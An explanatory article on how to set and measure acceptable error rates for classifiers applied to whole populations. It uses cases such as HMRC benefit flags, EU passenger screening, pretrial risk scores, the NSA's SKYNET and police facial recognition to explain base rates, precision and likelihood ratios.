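# Acceptable error rates for automated classifiers that act on whole populations

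## Flags, thresholds and the ways of counting errors

A population-wide classifier is an automated rule or model that a government or company applies to everyone in a large group, most of whom are under no suspicion, to flag a few of them. A flag marks a person as belonging to the group the operator is looking for. Tax authorities use these classifiers on benefit claimants, and border agencies use them on air passengers. In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used travel records to flag parents who seemed to have moved abroad while claiming Child Benefit, and suspended the payments of over 8,000 eligible claimants without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*.

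An ordinary investigation starts with a reason to look at someone, such as a complaint or a missing sum of money, whereas a population-wide classifier checks everyone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022), ruling on the EU's screening of air passengers, described checks that run continuously and "regardless of whether there is any indication" that the traveller is involved in terrorism or serious crime. Checking everyone changes how errors add up. A detective who is wrong about one suspect in twenty makes few mistakes because there are few suspects, but a classifier with the same error rate is applied to a whole population, nearly all of whom are innocent.

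### Three forms of classifier

The simplest classifier is a fixed rule that matches two databases. HMRC's rule picked out claimants whom Home Office data showed as absent from the UK for more than 12 weeks. Such a rule uses no statistics, and its errors come from the records. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that airline data record an intention to travel, so a cancelled trip can look like a departure. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the land border from Ireland looked as if they had never returned.

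A statistical risk tool gives each person a score, and the operator chooses a threshold at or above which people are flagged. Courts in the United States use these scores on over one million defendants a year. Many of the tools add up points for past convictions, arrests and missed court dates. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) reports that, although these defendants are already accused of something, in most jurisdictions only 2% to 5% of them are arrested for a violent felony before trial. Predicting violence among defendants therefore involves the same arithmetic as screening a mostly innocent population.

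Scores that count suspicious signs have a weakness of their own, which is coincidence. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that watches 1,000 attributes of each person, where each attribute has a 0.5% chance of matching a suspicious profile by accident. The system flags anyone with 15 matches or more. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 attributes named in advance is about one in 30 decillion, which sounds like perfect safety. But any 15 will do, and the average innocent person has five matches already. About 0.0226% of innocent people reach 15, or 226 people in a city of a million. (The model treats matches as independent of one another. Real habits are not, and Pollanen argues that correlation makes the problem worse.)

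A watchlist match compares names, faces or documents with a list of people the authorities already want. Its typical error is mistaken identity. The European Commission (2020), in its review of the EU's passenger screening, gives the example of a traveller who shares a name with someone on the list. The threshold for a match is how close the resemblance must be.

Real systems mix these forms. The EU's screening checks passengers against watchlists and tests their bookings against set criteria, such as a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose.

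### One million claimants

Take 1,000,000 people who claim a benefit. Suppose that 2% of them are ineligible, and that a classifier flags 80% of the ineligible claimants and 5% of the eligible ones. The figures are invented, but they are not outlandish, and they give these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Eligible | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
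| Total | 65,000 | 935,000 | 1,000,000 |

The main terms for describing a classifier can all be read off this table.

- The base rate is the share of the screened population that really belongs to the group being sought: 20,000 out of 1,000,000, or 2%.
- Sensitivity is the share of the people being sought whom the classifier flags: 16,000 out of 20,000, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent (here, eligible) people whom it flags: 49,000 out of 980,000, or 5%.
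- Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right: 16,000 out of 65,000, or about 25%.
- The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate: 80 divided by 5, or 16. An ineligible claimant is 16 times as likely to get a flag as an eligible one.

Published fraud figures are often percentages of money, whereas a base rate is a percentage of people. HMRC put fraud and error at 2.0% of Child Benefit spending in 2024–25, but that figure does not show what share of the 6.9 million families receiving the benefit was ineligible.

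Precision follows from the other quantities. Write π for the base rate, s for sensitivity and q for the false positive rate. The right flags make up a fraction sπ of the whole population and the wrong flags a fraction q(1 − π), so

precision = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π)).

This is Bayes' formula. With the numbers above it gives 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or 0.246, which is just 16,000 over 65,000 with everything divided by a million. There is also a version in odds that is easier to do in the head. Before any flag, the odds that a claimant is ineligible are 20,000 to 980,000, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which makes them 16 to 49. (Pollanen runs the formula backwards, to find how large a likelihood ratio a given precision requires.)

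So a flag from this classifier is evidence, but it is still wrong three times out of four. Many people find this hard to accept because they remember the 80% and the 5% but forget the 2%. Psychologists call this mistake base rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) illustrates it with breast cancer screening. If a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and gives a false positive for 10% of healthy women, and 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of the women who test positive have the disease.

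A better classifier does not always have better precision. In *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, the digital rights group epicenter.works describes a city of one million with 100 terrorists and a surveillance system that correctly classifies 99% of terrorists and 99% of everyone else. Its likelihood ratio is 99, about six times that of the benefit classifier. But it flags 99 terrorists and 9,999 innocent people, so its precision is below 1%, because terrorists are much rarer than the ineligible claimants were. The group also claims that improved accuracy cannot avoid this problem, which is too strong. If the false positive rate fell to one in 100,000 and nothing else changed, the system would flag about 10 innocent people and 99 terrorists, though a real system might not be able to reach that rate.

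Overall accuracy, the share of all people the classifier sorts correctly, is close to useless here. A program that never flagged anyone would score 98%, higher than the benefit classifier's 94.7%.

### What a tolerance can mean

The benefit classifier wrongly flags 49,000 eligible claimants, which is 5% of all eligible claimants and 75% of everyone it flags. An official could truthfully tell a parliament that the error rate is 5%, and a journalist could truthfully report it as 75%.

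Something very like this happened with the EU's passenger screening. In 2019 automated processing flagged 0.59% of passengers, and after staff had reviewed the flags they passed on 0.11% to the authorities. The European Commission presented these figures as proof of a targeted system that leaves the vast majority of honest travellers alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union took the same document and counted from the flags instead. It found that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be wrong matches. (The Commission's percentages actually give 84% for 2018 and 81% for 2019, so five in six is slightly too high for the later year.)

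The Court said that the screening's suitability depended essentially on the human review working properly. It did not conclude that the errors made the screening unsuitable. The human review is a second check, a separate test of flagged people before anyone acts against them. Being confirmed by a second check doesn't prove guilt either, and the result depends a lot on what counts as confirmation. epicenter.works quotes figures from the first months of Austria's passenger unit, when the system produced about 490 hits a day but only 51 confirmed matches in total.

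A tolerance is the level of error that someone with authority has decided to accept. It needs a denominator, and there are three sensible candidates for what it limits:

- the risk to each innocent person, which is 5% in the example;
- the share of flags that are wrong, which is 75%;
- the number of people harmed, which is up to 49,000, depending on what happens to them after the flag.

These measures diverge when the population changes. The table below shows results for the same classifier, with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, in different populations.

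| Screened population | Risk to each eligible person | Share of flags that are wrong | Eligible people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 claimants, 2% ineligible | 5% | 75% | 49,000 |
| 10,000,000 claimants, 2% ineligible | 5% | 75% | 490,000 |
| 1,000,000 claimants, 0.2% ineligible | 5% | 97% | 49,900 |
| 1,000,000 claimants, 50% ineligible | 5% | 6% | 25,000 |

An operator can therefore keep to one kind of limit while doing badly on the others. A 5% limit on individual risk permits 490,000 wrong flags if the population is big enough. A limit on the share of flags that are wrong does not protect innocent people where the base rate is high. In the last row, an operator could flag every claimant and be wrong half the time, well within a 75% limit. A limit of 49,000 people harmed would allow an agency with 98,000 eligible claimants to flag half of them.

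For this reason it seems safest to write down all three numbers, for a named population and a stated period. The period matters because an agency that repeats the screening every month gives each innocent person twelve chances a year of a wrong flag. Official advice is usually less specific. The National Audit Office told HMRC to state the level of risk it is willing to accept, so that staff understand it and can apply it consistently. That is good advice, but a department could follow it without telling its staff which of the three numbers it meant.

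### Ranking the consequences

None of these numbers says what a wrong flag costs the person who gets it. From lightest to heaviest, the usual consequences run roughly as follows:

1. An official rereads the file, and the person never hears about it.
2. A letter asks the person for documents.
3. Officers question or search the person, who perhaps misses a flight.
4. An agency or company suspends a payment, closes an account or refuses boarding.
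5. An authority makes a fraud finding and demands repayment, or someone reports the person to the police.
6. Police arrest the person, or a court orders detention.
7. The person dies.

Death belongs on the list because states also use classifiers to look for enemies. The US National Security Agency's SKYNET program applies machine learning to mobile phone records to find suspected al-Qaeda couriers. If an armed force attacks someone because of a flag like that, nobody can undo a mistake.

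Consequences are ranked by how hard they are to bear and how hard they are to undo. An action is severe if it is bad enough on either count, such as loss of income, a fraud finding, detention or a report to the police. The boundaries are blurry, since a stopped payment may be only a nuisance for two days but can make a family lose its home if it lasts three months.

Canada's federal government uses a similar ranking. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts automated decisions into four levels, from Level I, where impacts are typically "reversible and brief", to Level IV, where they are typically "irreversible and perpetual". Duties such as peer review, notice and staff training grow with the level, and at the higher levels a human must make the final decision. The level is assigned by a questionnaire, the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact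 Assessment tool*, which takes only 15% off a project's raw impact score if the project earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation. Putting the required safeguards in place afterwards does not lower the level, which can change only through a new assessment.

No single error rate is acceptable for every action a classifier can trigger. If the benefit agency sends a letter to all 65,000 flagged claimants, 49,000 eligible people spend an evening looking for payslips, and the agency gets a chance to stop 16,000 wrong payments. Many reasonable people would accept that. If the same numbers describe a classifier for future violence, and a court detains everyone it flags, the false positive rate is still 5%, but the court detains about four people for every one who would have committed violence. Pollanen calls this figure the number needed to detain, and it equals one divided by precision.

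Applying a tolerance strict enough for detention to every use would lead to more missed cases. With the same scores, an operator can flag fewer innocent people only by raising the threshold, which generally means finding fewer of the people it is looking for. Missing those people is much easier to justify when it keeps innocent people out of jail than when it only spares them a letter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related point about comparing groups of people: where a flag leads only to a second look, unequal rates of missed cases may be the concern, while for detention the concern is unequal rates of false positives.

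A single flag can also lead to increasingly serious actions. An unanswered letter may lead to a suspended payment, and then to a demand for several years' money. Each step needs its own acceptable error rate, because the rate accepted for sending a letter was not meant to apply to demanding money.

### The decisions to take

Anyone who sets a tolerance has to settle:

1. how many innocent people the classifier will probably flag, given the size of the population and the base rate;
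2. how to measure the error rate once the system is in real use;
3. where to put the threshold, and how many missed cases to accept in exchange for fewer wrong flags;
4. which groups to compare, and how unequal their errors may be;
5. who has the authority to accept the tolerance, and who answers for it;
6. what may follow from a flag alone, what needs a second check, and what no flag can justify;
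7. how flagged people find out, how they appeal and how they get off the list;
8. how quickly to expand from a pilot, and what level of error stops the system.

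## Estimating how many innocent people will be flagged

Before deploying a classifier, an operator can forecast its false flags by multiplying the number of innocent people it will screen by its false positive rate. The forecast will be rough because that rate has to come from a test, and test results can be misleading. But it is often enough to show that a plan cannot work, or can work only as an initial screen.

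Suppose a security service screens 10,000,000 people for 100 terrorists, using a classifier that flags 90% of terrorists and 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 terrorists and about 10,000 innocent people, so its precision is 90 out of 10,090, or 0.9%. The likelihood ratio is 900, far higher than the benefit classifier's 16. But the odds that a person is a terrorist were 1 to 99,999 before any flag, and multiplying them by 900 only raises them to about 1 to 111.

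Nobody would know in advance that there were exactly 100 terrorists, but this hardly affects the number of false flags. With 10 terrorists or 1,000, the classifier still flags about 10,000 innocent people, because nearly everyone is innocent either way. Precision would change much more, from 0.09% with 10 terrorists to 8% with 1,000. So an agency that has no idea how many targets exist can still estimate how many innocent people it will flag, but not how much good the flags will do.

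Repeated screening makes the forecast harder. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, warned the US Congress in 2003 that monthly screening of all Americans with a 0.1% error rate could wrongly identify as many as 3 million people a year. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, objected that this estimate assumes that most of each month's errors fall on new people, and could be up to ten times too high. A classifier that wrongly flags someone in January because of their habits will probably flag them again in February. For the 10,000,000 people above, twelve screenings would flag about 10,000 innocent people twelve times each if the errors always fell on the same people, and about 119,000 different innocent people at least once if each month's errors were independent. A forecast should give both figures.

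### How strong a flag has to be

In his 2026 paper Pollanen asks the question the other way round: given the base rate, how large a likelihood ratio does a classifier need before people can trust its flags? The derivation takes two steps. A precision of a is the same as odds of a to 1 − a, and the odds before any flag are π to 1 − π, where π is the base rate. Since a flag multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio (LR), precision reaches a only if

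LR × π/(1 − π) ≥ a/(1 − a).

Dividing both sides by the odds before the flag gives

LR ≥ [a/(1 − a)] × [(1 − π)/π].

This is Bayes' formula rearranged, so it applies equally to a points table, a neural network and an experienced officer's hunch. For 50% precision the first factor is 1, and at a 1% base rate the second is 99, so a guilty person must be 99 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent one. The first row below covers 100 terrorists among 10,000,000 people, and the other rows come from Pollanen.

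| Base rate | LR for 25% precision | LR for 50% precision | LR for 75% precision | LR for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 33,333 | 99,999 | 299,997 | 899,991 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 | 891 |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 147 | 441 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 | 97 | 291 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 | 171 |
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |

The table also limits the false positive rate. Even a tool that finds everyone it is looking for (100% sensitivity) needs a false positive rate of about 3.1% or less to reach a likelihood ratio of 32.3. If the tool finds only 40% of those people, the limit falls to about 1.2%.

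Pollanen puts current tools for predicting violence among US defendants at likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. The most direct evidence comes from data on 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, labeled as high-risk 39.6% of those whom police later arrested for violence and 9.2% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Its precision was 47%, but violent reoffending is defined broadly in the Broward data and has a base rate of 17.3%. At the base rates of 2% to 5% typical of violent felony arrests before trial, the same ratio gives a precision of 8% to 18%.

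The evidence for other tools is less direct. Most validation studies publish only the AUC, which is the chance that a tool scores a random person who reoffends above a random person who does not. One review found a median AUC of 0.68 for violence across 19 tools, and Pollanen infers from values like that that likelihood ratios are below 5 at the thresholds courts use. This is plausible, but an AUC does not determine the likelihood ratio at any particular threshold, and a very strict threshold might give a higher ratio. Pollanen concedes this for the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, but adds that such a threshold would flag very few people and miss most of the violent ones. The AUC also does not reflect how rare reoffending is. An AUC of 0.70 corresponds to a precision of roughly 70% if half of defendants reoffend, but roughly 10% if 3% do.

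A developer whose scores look too high may offer to recalibrate them, so that a score of 10% means a 10% chance of violence. This doesn't make the flags more accurate. Recalibration keeps everyone in the same order, so the people above the old threshold are also the people above the matching new one, and sensitivity, the false positive rate and their ratio don't change. If a court keeps a fixed rule such as "flag anyone above 50%", recalibration will change who gets flagged, but the court could get the same result by moving the threshold on the old scores. Only information that better separates people who will be violent from those who won't can raise the ratio. Pollanen opposes collecting more invasive data to get it.

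### The number needed to detain

Judges may find precision easier to grasp as the number needed to detain, which is how many flagged defendants a court detains for each violent offence it prevents, assuming detention does prevent it. For a likelihood ratio of 4, Pollanen gives 6 defendants at a 5% base rate, 9 at 3%, 13 at 2% and 25 at 1%.

The idea comes from medicine, where doctors count how many patients they must treat for one to benefit. Pollanen gives a range of 3 to 100 for effective treatments, so nine would be fairly good for a medical treatment. But patients who do not benefit have often only taken some pills, whereas eight of the nine defendants have lost their liberty for nothing. Pollanen proposes that risk reports state in plain words that the high-risk label is right about one time in nine.

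The bound is certain, but how well it applies to real courts is less certain. Only one public dataset allowed Pollanen to calculate a likelihood ratio directly. Arrest is also an imperfect measure of violence, since it partly reflects where police look. The problem is much smaller for common outcomes. Between 20% and 30% of defendants are arrested for something before trial, and at a 25% base rate a likelihood ratio of 3 is enough for 50% precision. Pollanen does not rule out using the same tools to plan services or to choose measures that don't take away anyone's liberty.

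A more awkward objection is that nobody observes what detained people would have done. If judges already detain the most dangerous defendants, the arrest rate among those they release is lower than the true base rate, and the required likelihood ratio is lower than the table suggests. The first of Pollanen's three replies is that a judge needs to know how likely a defendant is to be violent if released, and released defendants provide that evidence. This reply is weak because it assumes that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones. Pollanen accepts that the true base rate may be higher and says this makes the analysis "more conservative", but it makes the analysis less conservative, because a higher base rate makes the tools look better.

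The second reply is that the base rate would have to rise a great deal for the tools to reach 50% precision. A study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found that releasing defendants at the margin, meaning those about whom judges disagree, raised violent crime by only about 0.5 percentage points. This is little evidence about the defendants every judge would detain. But even if the base rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the likelihood ratio needed for 50% precision would fall only from 32 to about 16. A tool with a ratio of 6 reaches that precision only at a base rate of about 14%, nearly five times the 3% in the example. Pollanen's last reply is that if detained defendants really are that much more dangerous, judges are already finding them without the tool. This argument has some force, although judges who detain the right people may be relying on the tool's score.

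### When coincidences add up

All these calculations take the false positive rate as given, but people can underestimate it by an enormous factor for systems that count suspicious signs. In Pollanen's example, a system watches 1,000 attributes and flags anyone who matches at least 15, which includes about 226 innocent people per million. People would underestimate this rate because there are about 7 × 10³² different sets of 15 attributes among the 1,000, and matching all the attributes in any one set is enough for a flag.

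The calculation uses only the average number of matches per innocent person, which is five. When many possible matches are each unlikely and independent, the number that occur closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. The chance of exactly j matches is e⁻⁵ × 5ʲ / j!. Adding this up for j = 15, 16, 17 and so on gives the chance of at least 15 matches, which is 0.000226.

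The same formula can show what happens when the system grows. Suppose the operator starts watching 2,000 attributes and leaves the threshold at 15. The average innocent person now has 10 matches, and the chance of reaching 15 rises to about 8%, or some 83,000 people per million. The extra data alone have made the system useless, even though each coincidence is as unlikely as before. The operator would have to raise the threshold to 24 to get back below 226 people per million.

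Pollanen makes the stronger claim that beyond a critical scale no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure, but the model does not really establish this for a system anyone would run. In the original example, raising the threshold from 15 matches to 20 cuts false alerts from 226 per million people to about one per three million. The drawback would be missed targets, but the model doesn't include targets, so it can't be used to estimate how many would be missed. A threshold of 20 would miss few real terrorists if they match 40 attributes, but if they match only 12, even the original threshold of 15 would miss them.

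A DNA search has a much lower rate of chance matches because it compares everyone with one complete profile from a crime scene, which is like naming the 15 attributes in advance. Pollanen says random matches in such searches are so rare that a bigger database hardly weakens the evidence. A forecast of false flags therefore depends on whether the system requires a match on named attributes or accepts a match on any of them.

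### The case against data mining for terrorists

After September 2001, the US government looked into searching Americans' records for signs of terrorism. The best-known critics argued that terrorists are so rare that even an accurate search would flag many innocent people, and that there are too few examples of terrorism to learn from.

Bruce Schneier argues in *Data Mining for Terrorists* (2006) that data mining works when there is a clear profile to search for, a reasonable number of cases each year and only minor consequences from false alarms. Credit card fraud meets all three conditions. About 1% of the 900 million cards in the United States were stolen and misused each year, many thieves bought the same sorts of goods, and a false alarm led only to a phone call. For terrorism, Schneier imagines a system that sifts a trillion events a year, such as calls, emails and purchases, 10 of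 which are terrorist plotting. With a 1% false positive rate, the system raises 10 billion false alarms a year, which is about 27 million a day and a billion for every real plot.

The 27 million figure should not be used to forecast how many people will be flagged, because it counts events, and one person with odd habits could set off thousands of alarms. Schneier also counts credit cards for fraud but events for terrorism, which makes terrorism look rarer relative to fraud than it is. Counting people still gives a poor result, as the opening example showed.

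Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, put more weight on the lack of examples. Jonas was a scientist at IBM and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They point out that companies that predict shopping or card fraud learn from thousands or millions of past cases, whereas major terrorist attacks come every few years and each one is different. Looking for unusual behaviour instead does not help, because everybody is unusual in some way and terrorists can act normally. Even marketers with excellent data are wrong about more than 90% of the people they target. That error rate is fine for junk mail, but Jonas and Harper think it unacceptable for a terror investigation.

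After the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, searched American records for traits he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His search produced 1,200 names, including five of the 19 hijackers. Jonas and Harper point out that more than 99% of the list was wrong. Still, in a country of nearly 300 million people, its likelihood ratio was around 66,000, meaning a hijacker was that many times as likely as anyone else to be on it. The list would have been extremely valuable in August 2001, but Asher produced it when everyone knew who the attackers were and how they had operated, so it is very poor evidence that the method could find the next group.

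Jonas and Harper would rather have investigators start from known suspects and follow their connections. Two of the hijackers were on a government watchlist in August 2001, and had shared addresses, phone numbers and a credit card with others in the plot. Harper (2007) told a Senate committee that terrorism is too rare for sound statistical modelling. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) gives high priority to detecting attacks in advance, but concludes that automated identification of terrorists is "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" (quoted in The Noisy Channel's *NRC Report*, 2008).

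### SKYNET

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces leaked slides from June 2012 in which US National Security Agency (NSA) analysts describe using a classifier to search for al-Qaeda couriers. They searched about 55 million "selectors", meaning identifiers such as phone numbers, that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The classifier used 80 features of how people travelled and used their phones.

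The analysts had seven known courier selectors. They trained the classifier on six of them and 100,000 random Pakistani selectors that they assumed belonged to innocent people, then checked whether it could find the seventh. They repeated this for each courier in turn. With a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the false alarm rate was 0.18%. When they added training examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", the rate fell to 0.008%.

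Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that a false positive rate of 0.18% across 55 million selectors would produce about 99,000 false hits. The improved rate of 0.008% would produce about 4,400. If 100 of the selectors belonged to couriers, a number invented for illustration, the improved classifier would find 50 of them and have a precision of about 1%. Even with its likelihood ratio of 6,250, it would reach 50% precision only if about 8,800 selectors belonged to couriers.

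The test behind these rates was also weak. It included only seven couriers, so the 50% miss rate represents three or four people, and the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 90%. The 0.008% false alarm rate corresponds to eight false alarms among 100,000 test selectors, so chance alone could put the true number of false hits among 55 million anywhere between about 1,900 and 8,700. It is unclear from the slides whether the random selectors in the test were different from those in the training data. If they overlapped, the measured false alarm rate would be too low. For the extra training examples, analysts had kept only phone numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, so the classifier learned partly from people chosen for the behaviour it was supposed to discover. The assumption that random Pakistanis were innocent is less of a worry, since very few of them can have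 been couriers.

The analysts then scored all 55 million. According to the results table in *SKYNET*, the American Civil Liberties Union's more legible copy of the slides, 21 of the 500 highest-scoring selectors were already under NSA surveillance. A random 500 would have contained 0.64 on average. The analysts took this as a sign that their approach was promising, but being under surveillance does not make someone a courier, and the overlap does not show whether the other 479 were correctly flagged. The top scorer among those who had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore worked for Al Jazeera. A reporter covering militants may well travel and use a phone much as a courier does.

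The slides do not show whether anyone died because of a score. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones...* notes that the data scientist Patrick Ball strongly criticised the method, while Martin Robbins of *The Guardian* questioned whether and how the results fed into decisions about targets. Just Security thinks it unlikely that the program chose targets by itself, and more likely that analysts used it as one source among several. The drone program's secrecy makes this impossible to check. If that guess is right, the 4,400 false hits do not predict how many people would be killed, but they do show how much other evidence the analysts would have needed before treating a flagged person as a courier.

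SKYNET is partial evidence against Jonas and Harper's argument, since there was a pattern to learn. This is apparently because couriers travel repeatedly, whereas each attack happens once. But if perhaps one name in a hundred on a list is right, investigators can use it as a starting point, while using it to choose people to attack would be indefensible.

### What a weak flag can still do

Low precision does not by itself make a classifier useless, although the critics' arithmetic is correct. Schneier's *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* presents a calculation by Floyd Rudmin, a professor in Norway, who supposed that 1,000 terrorists live among 300 million Americans. If a system flags 40% of the terrorists and 0.01% of everyone else, its precision is 1.3%, meaning that 1.3% of the people it flags are terrorists. Under the much more favorable assumption that it flags 90%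 of the terrorists and 0.001% of everyone else, its precision is 23%. Rudmin calls even that useless because it is worse than a coin flip.

Several readers correctly replied that this comparison with a coin flip is wrong. Picking Americans by coin flip would yield one terrorist in 300,000, whereas the weaker system yields about one in 76. Whether one in 76 is good enough depends on what the agency does with the names. If checking each file takes an hour, about 18 people could get through all 30,400 names, including those of the 400 terrorists, in a year. If each name needs two weeks of fieldwork, the job would take more than 1,400 people, and investigators would question the neighbours of tens of thousands of innocent Americans.

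Kim Taipale, who ran a technology policy centre, made a similar case at the same hearing as Harper. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) accepts that a single pass over the whole population would produce about 100 false positives for every true one, even at 99.9% accuracy, but argues that a tool should get credit for its "lift", the improvement over searching without it. For example, a mailing with a 5% response rate fails with 95% of its recipients, but it halves the cost of each sale if a random mailing would get 2.5%. Taipale also argues that, although attacks are too rare to provide many examples, a system can learn to spot more common activities such as identity theft, weapons purchases and suspicious money transfers. This helps less than it might seem, because most identity thieves are not terrorists. Taipale makes a large concession to the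 critics by allowing flags to prompt further investigation but never to trigger serious consequences automatically.

A low enough false positive rate can also compensate for the rarity of the targets, though 50% precision in the opening example would require a rate of about one in 111,000. Behavioural scores seem to have much higher rates in ordinary use, but some kinds of evidence, such as DNA matches, can reach very low ones.

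The other way to improve precision is to screen fewer people. Jonas and Harper allow for this by making an exception for data already known to contain a high share of terrorists. Suppose informants and travel records narrow the 10,000,000 people to 10,000, including 50 of the 100 terrorists. The same classifier now flags 45 terrorists and about 10 innocent people, a precision of 82%, but the other 50 terrorists are never screened. This precision also depends on the false positive rate staying at 0.1%, which is doubtful, because people selected for resembling terrorists are harder to tell apart from them. If the rate in this group is 2%, the classifier flags 199 innocent people and precision drops to 18%. An agency that narrows its population therefore needs to test the classifier again on the people who remain.

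Using connections between people can improve accuracy further. Jensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of five people, 2% of them terrorist cells, with about half of all links staying inside a group. After scoring everyone once, they averaged each person's score with those of the people linked to them. Innocent people who had scored high by chance mostly had innocent contacts, whose lower scores reduced their averages. The second set of scores performed better than the first at every threshold. However, the researchers estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 people are terrorists, far below the simulated 2%, so real precision would be much lower.

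They also acknowledged that the method does almost nothing to catch someone who acts alone, and that terrorists who know about it can avoid contacting each other. It also assumes that the first round of mistakes falls on people at random. If a family or a group of friends shares an innocent habit, the classifier can misjudge all of them at once, and each person's score will seem to confirm the others'.

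## Measuring the error rate in real use

Once a classifier is running, its operator can count real mistakes instead of forecasting them. Published error rates are often less informative than they look, because the operator may have chosen a denominator that makes the rate look low, and usually knows little about the people the classifier missed.

### Errors per face and errors per alert

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, scanned about 3.1 million faces and received 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the false alert rate as 0.0003%, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. Dividing by the total number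 of alerts instead gives 0.48%, about 1,500 times as high.

Both figures are correct. The rate per face is the one a passer-by should care about, and it is very close to the false positive rate because almost nobody who walks past is on the watchlist. An officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert.

In London, the share of scanned faces that triggered a false alert and the share of alerts that were false were both low, but the first can be low when the second is high. The British Transport Police, which polices the railways, has been trialling the same supplier's software at London stations since February 2026. By June it had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. The best comparison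 is with the Met's six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 470,000 faces scanned and one false alert there, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests.

| | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Share of alerts that were false |
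|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, all deployments, 2024–25 | 3.1 million | 2,067 | 10 | 310,000 | 0.48% |
| Met, Croydon, 2025–26 | 470,000 | over 170 | 1 | 470,000 | under 0.6% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 330,000 | 100% |

The false alert rates per face are similar because false alerts come from innocent people walking past, and stations have plenty of those. A correct alert is possible only when a wanted person walks past. In the Met's year, about one face in 1,500 produced a correct alert, and at that rate the British Transport Police would have had about 220. One likely reason for the difference is the watchlist. The British Transport Police included only people of interest to that force, using its own custody photographs, whereas the Met's watchlist in 2026 usually held 17,000 to 19,000 images. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak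 results from rail trial* that by late September the station cameras had scanned over 500,000 faces, at a cost of about £320,000, and still had one false match and no arrests.

Police forces usually publish the error rate per face scanned. Western Australia's police reported a rate of 0.00065% for a five-month trial, or nine false alerts among 1,380,882 faces. According to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), the campaign group Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculated that rate. The force also reported 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. If those outcomes cover every correct alert without overlapping, about 3% of alerts were false.

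Operators of these systems sometimes confuse denominators or miscalculate percentages when they report error rates. The British Transport Police tells the public that in the Metropolitan Police's experience about "1 in 230,000 recognitions" is wrong. If a recognition means a match, the right figure is about 1 in 200, and 1 in 230,000 only makes sense as a rate per face scanned. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of every deployment from January to mid-October, lists one false alert among 12,308 faces in Uxbridge as a rate of 0.00008%. The correct rate is 0.008%, so someone apparently forgot to multiply by 100 when converting the proportion to a percentage.

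SE Londoner reports that the share of the Met's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Better software explains some of the drop, but a force can also reduce this share by putting more people on the watchlist or taking its cameras to places where more wanted people go.

### How many cases a low rate needs

When a system makes no errors in n innocent cases, statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper limit on its false positive rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small and drops to 5% when np is about 3. So if the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing an error would have been at least 95%.

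To show that a rate is below 1 in 100,000, an operator needs about 300,000 innocent cases with no errors. If there is one error, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of innocent cases, and the operator needs about 474,000 cases to support the same claim.

One false alert among 330,000 faces at London stations shows only that the error rate is probably below 1 in 70,000, and it could be as low as 1 in 6 million. By September, with over 500,000 faces, the upper limit had fallen to roughly 1 in 100,000. The Met's 10 errors in 3.1 million faces support a firmer claim that the rate is no worse than about 1 in 180,000.

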